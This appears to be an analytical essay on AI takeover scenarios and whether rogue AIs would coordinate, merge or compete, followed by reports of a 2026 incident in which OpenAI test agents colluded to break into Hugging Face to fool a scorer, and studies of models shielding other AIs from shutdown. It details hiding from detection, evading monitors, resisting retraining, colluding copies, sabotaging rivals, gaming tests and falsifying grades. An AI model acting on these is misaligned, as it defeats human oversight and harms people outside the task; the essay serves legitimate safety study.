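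Similar reasoning might keep selfish copies from attacking each other. If X expects Y to choose whatever X chooses, it should compare the outcome if both attack with the outcome if neither does. Two evenly matched copies that fight can each expect 40 chips, which is less than the 50 they already have. This argument is plausible while their situations are the same. Once X has found a weakness and Y hasn't, they face different choices, and X can no longer assume that Y will choose as it does.

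A selfish AI could deal with this before it makes any copies, when each future copy is equally likely to be the attacker or the victim. An attacker can expect 72 chips and a victim 8, an average of 40, so the AI would prefer a rule that forbids attacks. It would need to build the rule into the copies so firmly that the copy with the advantage couldn't drop it later. Sable's planted thoughts are an example of how an AI might try this, although Sable uses them to coordinate its copies against humans.

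It is uncertain whether Sable's goals are selfish. In *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, Yudkowsky and Soares list tendencies to pursue knowledge and skill, to test the limits of every problem and never to waste a scarce resource. If each copy wants to become more skilful itself, copies will compete for computing time. While all of Sable shares one memory, they have little reason to compete, because whatever one part learns, the rest learn too. A copy on a separate corporate network might prefer to keep the best hardware for itself.

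### Different evidence, later training and new owners

Copies that want the same thing can still disagree about how to get it. After its escape, Clippy has to guess whether anyone has noticed. Suppose hiding works 90 percent of the time if nobody has noticed and 10 percent of the time if somebody has, while a rapid takeover works half the time either way. Hiding is then better as long as the chance that someone has noticed is below 50 percent.

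Suppose ten separated copies make this judgment on their own evidence, each with a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that humans are onto it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one rushes is about 65 percent. The rest then lose their chance to hide, even though no copy has betrayed the others. They could avoid this by agreeing before they separate that no copy will act alone, but then a copy that really had been discovered would have to wait for permission.

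Clippy mostly avoids this problem by keeping its copies in touch. Its billion copies learn from simulated tasks and together gain about 114,000 years of experience an hour. Each copy gains only one hour of that experience, and the copies take several hours to exchange what they learned in each batch, so no copy has long to drift away from the rest. Governments then shut down large parts of the Internet, leaving many smaller networks running separately. A copy on one of those networks could spend weeks learning without the others.

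Later training is a greater danger than isolation because it can change what a copy wants as well as what it knows. Sable refuses to retrain itself for this reason, but the companies that buy Sable don't have this worry. A customer adapting a copy to its business might weaken or remove the planted thoughts without knowing they were there. The other copies might not notice, because the altered copy could still recognise them and understand the plan. It could even pretend to follow the plan while reporting the others.

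A hostile owner could do this deliberately. In Branwen's story, people capture one of the small copies, take it apart and learn how much computing power Clippy has. They might have learned more by retraining it to find other copies. If their opponents had more time, Clippy and Sable would need to be able to resist such retraining, as Agent-4 can. Smaller copies would be less useful to a captor, since a model that can do only one job has little information about the rest of the plan.

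### Why there is no partner to merge with

Clippy's only serious rival is LevAIthan, a much larger AI at a national laboratory that consists of many models, each less capable than a person. The models communicate in human-readable text or code, and the laboratory randomly replaces some of them with humans or fixed older models to block secret messages. This design makes LevAIthan slow. It notices that something is wrong on Monday but doesn't tell the staff to push the emergency button until much later that day. The staff run it again to rule out a false alarm. By then Clippy has sent bomb threats and hijacked drones, which set off the laboratory's own fail-safes and destroy LevAIthan's connections and power supply.

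Clippy wins because it is faster, but LevAIthan would have been a poor partner anyway, because an offer to divide the world would have had to pass between models in readable text, and sometimes through a human. The precautions that made LevAIthan lose the race would also have made a secret deal very hard to reach.

Sable mostly tries to prevent rival AIs from being built. It corrupts other companies' training runs, creates scandals, turns researchers against their employers and introduces small flaws into chips. An unfinished AI can't make threats or demand a share of anything, so Sable has no reason to bargain with it. Contact with a finished rival would be more dangerous, because the rival could tell humans what Sable was doing.

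Some military laboratories keep their computers off outside networks, so Sable can't reach them, and they might train a competitor. Partly for this reason, Sable looks for ways to weaken human control without destroying the infrastructure it needs. It causes a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity within six months, including a disproportionate number of AI researchers. Every GPU in the world then runs Sable-mini, which designs treatments for individual patients. That would leave no chips for training a competitor, and people would have chosen this themselves.

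Sable's sabotage has to work against every serious project. If it had a 95 percent chance of stopping each of ten projects, it would stop them all only about 60 percent of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?* that if three responsible companies decline to build superintelligence, a fourth, irresponsible one will build it. If so, Sable can't count on companies being cautious, and its first failure could leave it facing an AI as capable as itself.

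The If Anyone Builds It website says the story has only one AI as smart as Sable "in part because it's realistic." Recent experience gives some grounds for doubt. Many recent leads on Epoch AI's index lasted only weeks, whereas Sable expands for about five months after the release of Sable-mini before rivals become its main concern. Sable does have an unusual advantage, because Galvanic trains it with a new method that makes it more capable the more chips it runs on. But other companies could discover the same method, and *More Was Possible*, a review in Asterisk, criticizes the book for doing little to justify the idea of a sudden jump from below human ability to above it.

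The criticism seems fair, though it applies more to the beginning of Sable's story than to the rest. Sable needs three years and a great deal of sabotage to become superintelligent, so the later chapters depend on it having enough of a lead at the start to sabotage everyone else without being caught, rather than on one enormous leap.

Clymer's story has a related difficulty. U3's company ignores warnings because it fears falling behind. Rivals close enough to frighten it could probably build something like U3 within months. U3 can still win if self-improvement lets it pull away in that time. Otherwise, it will have to sabotage the rival AIs or bargain with them, and it will have less time to choose if the race is more competitive.

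The lead also has to stay secret. Foresight Institute's *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS* warns that in a world with several nuclear powers, even the expectation of a takeover by one AI could be an existential risk, because a country that expected to lose everything might attack first. Sable keeps its lead secret by not proving the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved math problem, although it could. Clippy can't hide for as long, but it acts so quickly that governments are still working out what is happening when Clippy2 appears.

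Even an AI that has removed every rival on Earth may meet others in space. Clippy launches the world's remaining intercontinental missiles because it can't be completely sure that the universe is empty. Yudkowsky and Soares end their story with aliens whose expansion stops at the galaxies Sable has already taken. These aliens may have built superintelligences that share their values. By then Sable's copies would be so far apart that a message between them would take millions of years. They could no longer share memories or correct each other, so whether they remained one agent would depend on how well Sable had fixed their goals before they left.

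## Stories that begin with many AIs

In the stories of Clippy, Sable and U3, one AI gets far ahead before anyone can build a serious rival. Other writers assume that people will already be using many AIs by the time any of them is dangerous. They have to explain how those AIs deal with each other, and in some of their stories the number of AIs does not fall.

### A catastrophe without a pact

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that the familiar image of one malicious AI surprising its makers is probably wrong unless AI progress is very fast. In the first half of the essay, people use machine learning to pursue whatever they can measure. Police forces reduce complaints instead of crime, companies raise profits by manipulating their customers, and humans gradually lose control of society, even if no AI seeks power.

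The second half of Christiano's story is about AIs that seek influence. Training tries out many ways to behave and keeps the ones that score well. An AI that wants influence will score well, because doing its job is a good way to get more of it. Giving more responsibility to AIs that seem well-behaved then mostly rewards seeming well-behaved. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such AIs. He is somewhat reassured that training changes an AI gradually, so it might be doing roughly the right thing before it is clever enough to fake it.

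Influence-seeking AIs cooperate with people until people depend so much on automation that they couldn't recover from a mass failure of automated systems. The turning point probably comes during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems stop working as intended, which makes the crisis worse, and more systems follow. Each AI acts without any agreement with the others, having noticed that it now has more to gain from the aftermath than from continued good behaviour.

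A simple example shows how hard this would be to predict. Suppose that 100 automated systems each abandon their duties once a certain number of others have failed. One does so after a single failure, another after two, and so on up to 99. If an attack disables one system, all the others follow, one after another. But if the most sensitive system had waited for two failures instead of one, no others would have followed. An inspector who looked at the average system would see no difference between the two cases.

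People would have to find out what each AI would do in a crisis that hasn't happened yet. Looking for secret messages would not help, because the AIs in this story don't need to send any.

In Christiano's *What failure looks like*, many influence-seeking systems remain after the crisis, and people can probably no longer get rid of them. The systems are hard to count, because Christiano allows that the influence-seeking reasoning could be located in a single computer or spread across a whole economy of interacting agents. He also doesn't specify how the surviving systems would treat each other. He observes that patterns that expand their own influence tend to take over a large system unless competition or deliberate suppression stops them. Once people have lost control, the only competition comes from other AIs, so the number of AIs could still fall.

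### Companies that trade mainly with each other

In Christiano's story, a sudden breakdown ends human control. Two years later, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch described a slower loss of control without a breakdown. Technology companies sell software that can manage a business, and managers find that it can do nearly all of their work. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies negotiate faster and more inventively, so they increasingly trade with each other, first in materials, construction and utilities, and then in a new kind of robotic manufacturing that can build almost anything. Within a few years, most of them have replaced all their human workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

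Critch calls the result the production web. Its companies sell people excellent goods at very low prices, so nobody can easily show in court that they do harm. They switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, which leaves regulators without records to audit. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives threaten human survival, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them. The companies then no longer need to please people, and they use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen.

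Critch tells the story three times with different details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks and governments adapt, and countries with loose rules attract the companies and grow rich, while strict countries loosen their rules or lose importance. All three versions end the same way because competition to produce more pushes them in the same direction. Critch compares this to friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the rest keep walking and the stray catches up, and it makes little difference who is in front. He calls this kind of process robust and "agent-agnostic", meaning that it tends to run its course whoever carries out each step.

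A common objection is that the companies' AIs must already be misaligned for this to happen. An AI that really served its shareholders could automate just as thoroughly, trade just as quickly and still spend some of the proceeds on keeping people alive. The cost may be small. Suppose two companies start at the same size and earn 50 percent a year. One reinvests everything, and the other spends a tenth of its profits on people. After ten years the second company still has about 42 percent of their combined wealth and is 41 times as large as when it started. After fifty years its share falls to about 16 percent, but it is vastly richer than when it started.

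This arithmetic assumes that the larger company can't take the smaller one's property and that the generous company loses only a little speed. Defenders of the story reply that companies with no aim except growth would have their biggest advantage early, while markets are changing quickly. Boards that fear falling behind would tell their AIs to act first and report later, even if every board would prefer that they all slow down. On this account, the disaster is a failure to make a deal, and AIs that are fairly loyal to their owners could still take part in it.

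### Is the production web a merger?

The production web looks like a single entity from outside, since it sustains and defends itself and pushes people aside. Critch prefers not to call it an agent because he thinks this would cause more confusion than it's worth. For readers who want to, he offers an informal definition, under which a process running on several agents is itself an agent if its boundary cuts across theirs and it tends to keep working when someone interferes with one of them. The production web would probably qualify, because other companies would take over the business of any that closed.

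But the web is not a merger, because each company keeps its own goal of maximising production in its industry. If a steel producer could safely seize a rival's mines, it presumably would, and no part of the web would treat this as the web harming itself. People could in principle bargain with Consensus-1, which can decide what all of its chips do, but nobody could accept an offer on behalf of the whole web. People would have to make separate deals with its companies, and any company that agreed to slow down would lose business to the rest.

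Critch proposes giving every AI a strong preference against harming people. He also proposes reducing the competitive pressure and giving the companies better ways to cooperate. He thinks both interventions are valuable and probably necessary. Shutting down one misaligned AI could end Clippy's story or Sable's if someone did it early enough, but it would achieve little in Critch's story.

The web could later become a merger if the companies let one AI plan production for all of them in exchange for shares of the total output. That AI would be their joint successor. The companies would have a reason to agree to this arrangement, because a single planner would not waste resources competing with itself. Ordinary company takeovers could also reduce the number of companies, though Critch's stories don't include any.

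### Who coordinates with whom

Scott Alexander's *Tales of Takeover in CCF-World* (2023) compares several outcomes that start from a world based on the Compute-Centric Framework (CCF), a report by Tom Davidson that forecasts fast but continuous AI progress. In this world, people hand much of the economy to millions of AI assistants of nearly human ability, and no single model gets far ahead of the others. Alexander developed the stories in conversations with people involved in the report, including Kokotajlo.

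The branches differ mainly in how the AIs treat each other and whether their arrangements include people.

| Branch | How the AIs deal with each other | Where this leaves people |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment mostly works | They keep the peace and respect each country's independence | Human governments still give the orders |
| Misaligned AIs keep the existing institutions | They earn money and pursue their goals under shared laws | Poor and without much power, but with legal rights |
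| Misaligned AIs agree to exclude people | Their factions have no fear of being excluded next | Expendable |
| Each company's AI forms a faction | Copies act together, and factions sign treaties | Outside the treaties, with little to bargain with |

Existing institutions survive in the second branch only because there are so many AIs, with such varied goals, that each finds the institutions useful. Alexander asks why such AIs wouldn't take what little people had left, and looks for answers in the history of Native Americans, who lost their wars with European settlers but kept some land and rights. One reason they kept them is moral, and AIs may not share it. Another is that a weak group can still do more damage than its remaining property is worth, but this protection would fade as AIs became stronger.

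The last reason is that taking rights from one group frightens others who could be next. Many groups therefore defend legal rights as an agreed limit, because each of them relies on it. This could protect people if some AIs worried that they could be next. It would fail if people were so obviously different from AIs that no AI saw their treatment as a warning. Kokotajlo gave only about a 5 percent chance that something like the second branch would work.

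The number of factions matters a great deal in these stories. Kokotajlo imagined three to ten companies that could train the largest models, each with one base model whose copies share the same basic values. That would leave only a handful of factions. A hive mind that agrees with itself would not need elections or courts, and its dealings with other hive minds would look more like treaties between countries. If companies trained every copy differently, so that the AI running a factory had different goals from the one directing traffic, there would be many more factions, and people might find allies among them. When Alexander asked whether this was worth trying to bring about, Kokotajlo thought it might help a little, but only if a long chain of other assumptions held.

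The same essay considers offering an amnesty to any AI that admits it is misaligned, for instance by giving it its own datacenter. An AI that could take over the world alone would decline, but one of many weak AIs, whose best prospect is a minor place in someone else's coalition, might accept if it trusted people to keep their promise.

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) assumes that AIs coordinate and does not argue for it. Karnofsky asks readers to suppose, "for some weird reason", that people keep building AIs that work together to overthrow humanity. He then argues that such AIs could win without being any cleverer than people. The computing power needed to train the first human-level AI would be enough to run several hundred million copies of it for a year. These copies could earn money, recruit human helpers and find somewhere safe from shutdown to build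 up their strength.

Karnofsky rejects the idea that competing companies and governments would create a balance of power. He thinks the outcome depends on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of people. This follows if the AIs are all on one side. If half of the copies sided with humans, the outcome would depend on how the two groups of AIs compared with each other. When a reader asked how AIs with different goals would coordinate, Karnofsky said this was outside the essay's scope. He thought there was at least a reasonably high chance that AIs would share many goals or find it easier to work with each other than with people, because companies might develop them all in very similar ways.

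Karnofsky cites Christiano's essay as an example of the general kind of story he has in mind. But Karnofsky's AIs are waiting for a chance to band together, while Christiano's only have to react to a shared crisis.

### A million rogue AIs

Alvin Ånestrand's *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025) changes *AI 2027* by letting AIs escape early and in large numbers. The first wave of escapes begins in mid-2026, after a company openly releases a model that can copy itself between rented servers. Some people run it carelessly and others set it loose on purpose. By November about 100,000 instances are running without human control, and Ånestrand sorts them into four kinds by their goals.

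- About 70 percent earn money, legally or not. Most send some of it to the people who launched them, and the rest spend it on more copies of themselves.
- About 20 percent wage cyberwar. They start out with a government's resources, and the government can deny any connection.
- About 7 percent pursue miscellaneous aims, from helping as many people as possible to spreading a particular message.
- About 3 percent try to cause harm. Their share stays small because the authorities hunt them first, but it never reaches zero, as AIs of the other kinds keep turning destructive.

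These AIs deal with each other in many ways. They can find work on a marketplace called the Black Box, which someone, possibly an AI, has set up on the dark web. Some try to free other AIs from the companies that own them. Some join online communities where people and AIs work together to improve AI systems. In early 2027, several hundred thousand rogues of all four kinds and a few million people support a movement for AI rights. The AIs of companies such as OpenBrain help governments hunt down rogues, with American models protecting America's allies and Chinese models protecting China's.

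In the spring, OpenBrain's stolen model Agent-2 becomes available to anyone with enough chips and replaces most of the earlier rogue AIs. The number of rogues reaches about a million by April and 1.7 million by the middle of the year. Most now have the same weights, but they are no more united than before because their instructions still differ. The four kinds of rogue AI don't act as united groups either. A Chinese and an American cyberwar agent belong to the same kind and may be copies of the same model, but they attack each other's side.

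The rogues gain little power. Agent-2 needs so much hardware that there could never be more than a few million instances of it, Ånestrand told a reader. The rogues also can't match the leading companies' research. In *What if Agent-4 breaks out*, a post he wrote while planning the scenario, he describes the early rogues as too dumb to be a major concern and keeps most events the same as in *AI 2027* until a much stronger AI escapes.

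In October 2027, Agent-4 learns that OpenBrain wants to replace it with a safer model, breaks out and starts to develop Agent-5 on computers elsewhere. While planning the story, Ånestrand expected OpenBrain to send modified versions of Agent-4 to track down the escaped one. If the modifications worked, this would be a true split, with copies of one AI hunting each other. If they didn't, OpenBrain would be relying on Agent-4's allies to catch it.

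The escape frightens America and China into cooperating. They jointly develop Consensus-1, an aligned superintelligence, and new secure hardware that denies rogue AIs the chips they need. Agent-5 has fewer resources than its opponents, but each side could destroy the other, so it accepts territory in space and leaves the rest alone. The world settles into two politically balanced halves, which expand into the solar system together under a treaty that superintelligent AI oversees.

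The population falls from more than a million AIs to two that matter, without any mergers. Agent-2 copies displace weaker rogues, and the new hardware takes chips away from the rest. Two governments create Consensus-1 here, rather than rival AIs as in *AI 2027*. The many weak AIs still affect the result, because a year of scams, blackouts and a pandemic makes it politically possible for America and China to cooperate.

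Many weak rogue AIs could also leave the world divided. In *AI and Leviathan*, another scenario that Ånestrand compared with his own, simple AIs spread across the Internet like the early computer worms. Countries respond by taking over their own computing and telecommunications, and online platforms close themselves off to keep out bots. Each walled-off network could then develop its own AIs, which might increase the number of separate parties.

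### Does the first powerful AI stop the others?

The case for expecting the number of AIs to fall to one doesn't depend on mergers. An AI strong enough to control the future has a reason to stop others from reaching the same position, so the first to get there will try to remain the only one. The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein examined this argument in a draft on the "polarity problem", the question of how likely a future with one dominant AI is compared with a future with several. The argument has six premises, and they don't discuss the last.

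1. The first powerful AI would gain a lot by disabling its rivals, since they might interfere with its plans or attack it later.
2. It knows that it is first, or is at least fairly confident of it.
3. It can finish an attack before the others finish their defences.
4. A failed attack would not cost it too much.
5. It can't get a better result by making a deal.
6. After winning, it stays one agent even as it runs countless copies of itself.

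For the third premise they use a simple model. The lag time is how far the second AI is behind the first. The attack time is how long the first needs to plan and carry out an attack once it is able to, and the defence time is how long the second needs to protect itself. The first AI wins if:

attack time < lag time + defence time

Suppose that the attack takes 100 days, the defence takes 50 and the second AI is 51 days behind. The attack succeeds one day before the defence is ready. If both AIs have fewer resources, so that attack and defence each take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 days and the defence is ready after 126. A shortage of resources therefore favours the defender, as long as it doesn't also lengthen the lag.

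The model predicts a single winner whenever defence takes longer than attack, however small the lag. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think this is fairly likely in cyberwarfare, at least when both sides invest little, because an attacker needs only one weakness that the defender has missed. With much larger investments, the defender may find nearly all its weaknesses. They also give the example of someone who expects the lag to be months and an attack to take days. The probabilities they assign to that person imply at least a 92 percent chance of a single winner.

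The leading American companies in the 2026 scenario are only about a month apart. A first strike could still succeed, but only if the attack were quick or the defence slow. The short lag also weakens the second premise, since an AI that can't see inside its rivals' laboratories may not know whether it is ahead. An AI that might be behind has good reason to spend its time on defence.

The fourth premise depends on how bad a failed attack would be for the attacker. An AI that values total victory at 1, being left alone at 0.6 and a failed attack at 0.5 should attack if its chance of winning is above 20 percent. If sanctions or retaliation by the other AIs would lower the value of a failed attack to 0.1, the threshold would rise to about 56 percent.

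Each additional rival also makes victory less likely. If the attacker has an independent 90 percent chance of defeating each rival, it has about a 66 percent chance of defeating four and a 43 percent chance of defeating eight. With the higher threshold, it would attack four rivals but not eight. Rivals built in different ways are harder to defeat together because they won't all share one weakness. But if every company uses the same security software, a single flaw could let the attacker disable every rival at once, and the number of rivals would hardly matter.

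The model assumes the fifth premise, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend using Fearon's two reasons for war, private information and an inability to commit. A weaker AI has no reason to make concessions for peace if the leader can accept them and attack anyway. They accept that large gains from trade might change this. But every story in which AIs design Consensus-1 depends on their finding a way around the commitment problem, and the model leaves out that possibility.

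They still prefer a future with several AIs. If each new AI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, a takeover by one AI gives people a 10 percent chance of a good future. If many AIs survive, about a tenth should be on humanity's side, and even a small group can have influence in a coalition. They admit that constant warfare between AIs could kill people as bystanders, which would weaken the case.

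A bigger problem is that each AI's chances of being aligned may not be independent of the others'. If companies train their AIs in similar ways, as Karnofsky expects, nearly all of them may turn out aligned or nearly all misaligned, and a large population would be no safer than a single AI. If only a tenth were aligned, that tenth would also have to be included in whatever the other nine tenths agreed on.

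### Laws and trade instead of merger

Instead of attacking each other or merging, AIs of similar strength might do better by respecting each other's property and trading under common rules, as the misaligned AIs do in Alexander's second branch. This argument depends on separate premises.

1. No AI expects to be able to defeat all the others.
2. The AIs have something to offer each other, so that war would cost them more than the damage it did.
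3. If one AI breaks the rules, enough of the others will act against it.
4. Living under rules costs less than agreeing on a merger.
5. These conditions last.

The second premise is plausible for AIs that control different places, factories or kinds of research. It is weaker for skills, because an AI that can copy another's abilities doesn't need to keep trading for them. An AI that wanted only raw materials might also see every trading partner as a source of materials to take.

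Alexander's point about legal rights supports the third premise. Ten equally strong AIs could deter one another from attacking, since an attacker would face nine opponents. Each of the nine might prefer to let the others fight, but they also know that an attacker that doubled its resources by winning would be more dangerous to all of them. How strongly they react depends on whether they see the victim as similar to themselves.

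The fourth premise becomes more convincing as the number of AIs grows. Two merging AIs have to agree on one weight and check one successor, but ten would have to agree on ten shares, and each would have to trust a design that nine others had contributed to. They would have to reopen the agreement if an eleventh AI appeared, whereas a newcomer can obey existing laws without anyone rewriting them. An AI under law also keeps its own goals and can change its mind later. But it has to keep spending resources on courts, inspections and defence, which led Wei Dai to think AIs would prefer to merge.

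The last premise is the most likely to fail. The production web shows how rules could stay in force while the balance of power shifted, as companies that reinvested everything slowly outgrew the rest. AIs that improve themselves could overtake one another much faster. If one of ten AIs came to hold 60 percent of all resources, the other nine together could no longer be sure of stopping it, and it would obey the law only while doing so served its goals.

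Mergers could upset the balance even if every AI grew at the same speed. If four of the ten combined, the new agent would be four times as strong as any remaining rival, and the other six would have good reason to combine too or to join it on whatever terms they could get. A legal order among AIs would therefore need something like antitrust law. Enforcing it would be difficult, because AIs could merge in secret by adopting the same goals and continuing to sign their contracts separately. The others might discover the merger only when the merged AIs refused to punish one of their own.

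## What tests and incidents show about AIs cooperating

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing worked together, without permission, to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to pass a test, not to seize power, but the incident is probably the best evidence so far of what large numbers of real AI agents do when they discover one another.

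### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which an agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string, called the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended most of them to work alone. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

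On 8 July, agents that were stuck found a way to leave messages for one another. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, but AI agents did most of the reading because many transcripts were millions of tokens (word fragments) long.

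Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read ExploitGym's paper and believed the scorer would also check how they got the flag, so they looked for ways to fool it. Most of them attacked Hugging Face, hoping to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version did not check how they got the flags, so the agents could have passed by submitting the ones they had calculated on the first day.

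### Why 500 agents stayed out

About 500 agents used the message board but did not join the attack, and most of them were probably not refusing. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90 percent of them joined, so at most about 50 of the 500 were long-standing members that stayed out. The rest had spent little time there or were not running at the right moment. Some early agents had small computing budgets and finished before the attack took off on 11 July. Until then, most activity had gone into projects for fooling the scorer, although some agents helped each other look for genuine solutions.

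METR describes one agent that refused because it judged the activity malicious. Other agents set different limits. One wanted to email a real researcher to ask for access to a dataset, and asked the board for consent. Another vetoed the email because it would manipulate someone outside the test, and the agent that proposed it dropped the idea.

We can't infer from the 90 percent figure how a typical copy of the model would behave. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were only 6 percent of them. Most of the 1,200 had impossible tasks, and those that used the most reasoning effort were mainly responsible for the incident. All 1,200 had already chosen to communicate without permission.

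About 20 percent of the agents on the board were involved until one of them confirmed a way into Hugging Face's servers. Within hours, the share passed 90 percent. This looks like the cascade in Christiano's *What failure looks like*, where each system that abandons its duties gives others a reason to follow. One agent accepted that the attack was out of bounds but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These agents sent thousands of messages, though, which Christiano's AIs don't need to do.

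### One model, many tasks

About 95 percent of the attackers were copies of one internal research model, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. Copies of both used the same board, but Sol agents may have been less likely to join the attack. METR's main search for agents that had used the board found 1,196 transcripts, 122 of them from Sol. If 5 percent of the 700 attackers were Sol agents, about three in ten Sol agents on the board took part, compared with about six in ten copies of the internal model. These figures are rough, and the Sol agents may have had smaller budgets or run at different times.

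The agents had different programs to break into, but nearly all of them needed to get past the same scorer. METR had an AI classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The AI classified 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, while only 21 mentioned helping peers or the group. The investigators did not check the classifications closely. If these classifications are right, most agents wanted the same thing for their own tasks and were not working toward a shared goal.

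Some agents went further and ran experiments that could ruin their own chances, because the results would help others. This fits the claim in *AI 2027* that individual copies care about the collective and don't mind being shut down. But the agents that organised this research often recruited volunteers with little budget left. Many volunteers also believed they could no longer pass, because their transcripts showed they had seen the calculated flag. One agent with a large budget hesitated to give up its run, but agreed after concluding that its own prospects were perhaps "already near zero".

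Another agent devised an experiment that would tell the others about the scorer after its own run ended. When its turn came, it estimated the risk to its own task at perhaps more than 20 percent and the likely benefit at less than 5 percent, and cancelled the experiment. It acted like a copy that values the group's success but gives its own task considerable weight. METR saw no real free-riding, which is not very surprising because sharing a discovery usually requires little sacrifice from an agent.

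### Disorder among copies

The agents did not always work together smoothly, even though they had the same weights. Some ignored requests to stop and blocked each other's work. One announced a plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. On 13 July an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action nobody wanted. In response, agents began signing their messages with cryptographic keys so that others could check who had written them. At least 19 agents published keys and sent 429 signed messages that week, but at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

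The agents also took goals from one another too readily. OpenAI describes one that stopped before running code on Hugging Face's systems because it had no authority to run it. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. Social pressure can apparently hold a group together even when its members have doubts, which makes a split less likely but leaves the group vulnerable to anyone who can imitate a leader.

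OpenAI believes that the unauthorised contact grew out of training in which it let agents delegate work to each other. Agent-4 learns to cooperate in a similar way in *AI 2027*, inside giant virtual corporations of its copies. OpenBrain later exposes Agent-4 by isolating those copies. OpenAI's agents made contact even though it had meant to keep them apart, so the first doubt about OpenBrain's plan is whether the isolation would hold.

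### Do models prefer their own copies?

The July incident is weak evidence on this, because so few of the agents came from a second model. Economic games allow a cleaner comparison. In a public goods game, each player decides how much money to put into a common pot, which the organiser increases and divides equally among the players. With four players and a pot that grows by 60 percent, each dollar contributed returns $1.60 to the group but only 40 cents to the player who gave it. A selfish player therefore gives nothing, while a player that cares only about the group's total gives everything. Copies that compete for their own payoffs should behave very differently from copies that share one goal.

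*The AI in the Mirror* (2025) used a repeated version of this game and told models that they were playing either another AI agent or themselves. The label changed how much they cooperated but did not reliably make them cooperate more. Models told they were playing themselves could not verify this, and may have treated it as a hint about what the experimenter wanted. The result is evidence against the idea that copies automatically side with each other, but it does not show that more capable copies would fail to do so.

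More reasoning can also make models less generous. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) compared models such as GPT-4o with reasoning models such as o1 in several cooperation games. Groups that contained more reasoning models cooperated less and earned less over repeated rounds. The July agents also reasoned at great length, but they shared almost everything. The difference is probably that an agent can still use a discovery after posting it, while a player who gives away a dollar no longer has it. If this is right, copies of an AI should share knowledge readily but have more trouble dividing chips, which only one of them can use at a time.

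*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) tested language models in a game of sharing network capacity and in Cournot competition, where firms decide how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. In a simple example of Cournot competition, two firms have no costs and the price is 100 minus their total output.

| What the firms do | Price | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|
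| Compete, each producing about 33 | 33 | 1,111 |
| Cooperate, each producing 25 | 50 | 1,250 |
| One produces 25, the other cheats with 37.5 | 37.5 | 938 and 1,406 |

The models tended to cooperate when they had the opportunity. This kind of cooperation harms customers, so it resembles, on a small scale, the alliances in takeover stories, where AIs gain by working together against people. But the result depended on the prompt and the model, and the same work cites earlier studies in which popular models behaved almost at random. A tendency to cooperate is also much weaker than a deal. In the example, each firm still gains by cheating, and a model that identifies this incentive may cheat.

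### Deals between programs that read each other

A commitment would remove the temptation to cheat. In an open-source game, each player submits a program instead of choosing a move, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. Suppose two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In an ordinary single round, both do best to defect. But each could submit a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against any other program. Both then get 3, and a player who switches to a different program gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium.

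This program is brittle, because a harmless difference in the code, such as a renamed variable, would end the cooperation. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models wrote programs that analysed the opponent's code and adapted to it. Such programs could in principle recognise a friendly program whose code was written differently, but they could also be deceived by a program that looked friendly and defected anyway.

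These experiments support one part of the Consensus-1 stories, because they show that current models can already write a conditional promise and take account of someone else's. But the programs in the experiments are short enough to read, and the rules guarantee that the program each player reads is the one that will run. DeepCent-2 would have to check an entire AI and the chips it runs on, without an organiser to enforce the rules.

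The July agents had no such guarantee either, and they mostly shared without bargaining. METR found only a few explicit trades, including one in which two agents agreed to look after each other's files in case either crashed. Another agent volunteered for an experiment that would probably end its chance of passing, then tried to postpone it by two hours. A fellow agent urged it to keep its word, arguing that it could no longer pass anyway and that the result would help hundreds of others. The volunteer decided that fairness required it to go ahead, although METR could not confirm that it went through with the experiment. By then it had little to lose by keeping its promise, so the episode is weak evidence of what an AI would do if it could gain half the universe by breaking one.

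### When one AI judges another

In the 2026 scenario by AI Futures Project, officials ask Elara-3 to test Agent-4, and the plan depends on Elara-3 reporting honestly. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* suggests that people can't take such honesty for granted. Its researchers gave eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, tasks in which another AI faced shutdown. They told each model about its past dealings with the other AI but never asked the model to protect it.

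All eight models protected the other AI in at least some cases. They made deliberate errors, disabled shutdown processes, pretended to comply or tried to copy the other AI's weights somewhere safe. The rate reached 99 percent with an AI that had been cooperative, but models sometimes protected AIs they recognised as uncooperative too. In tests where the model had to grade the other AI's work, some models pretended to grade accurately when they thought people were watching, then altered the scores when they thought nobody was, according to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026).

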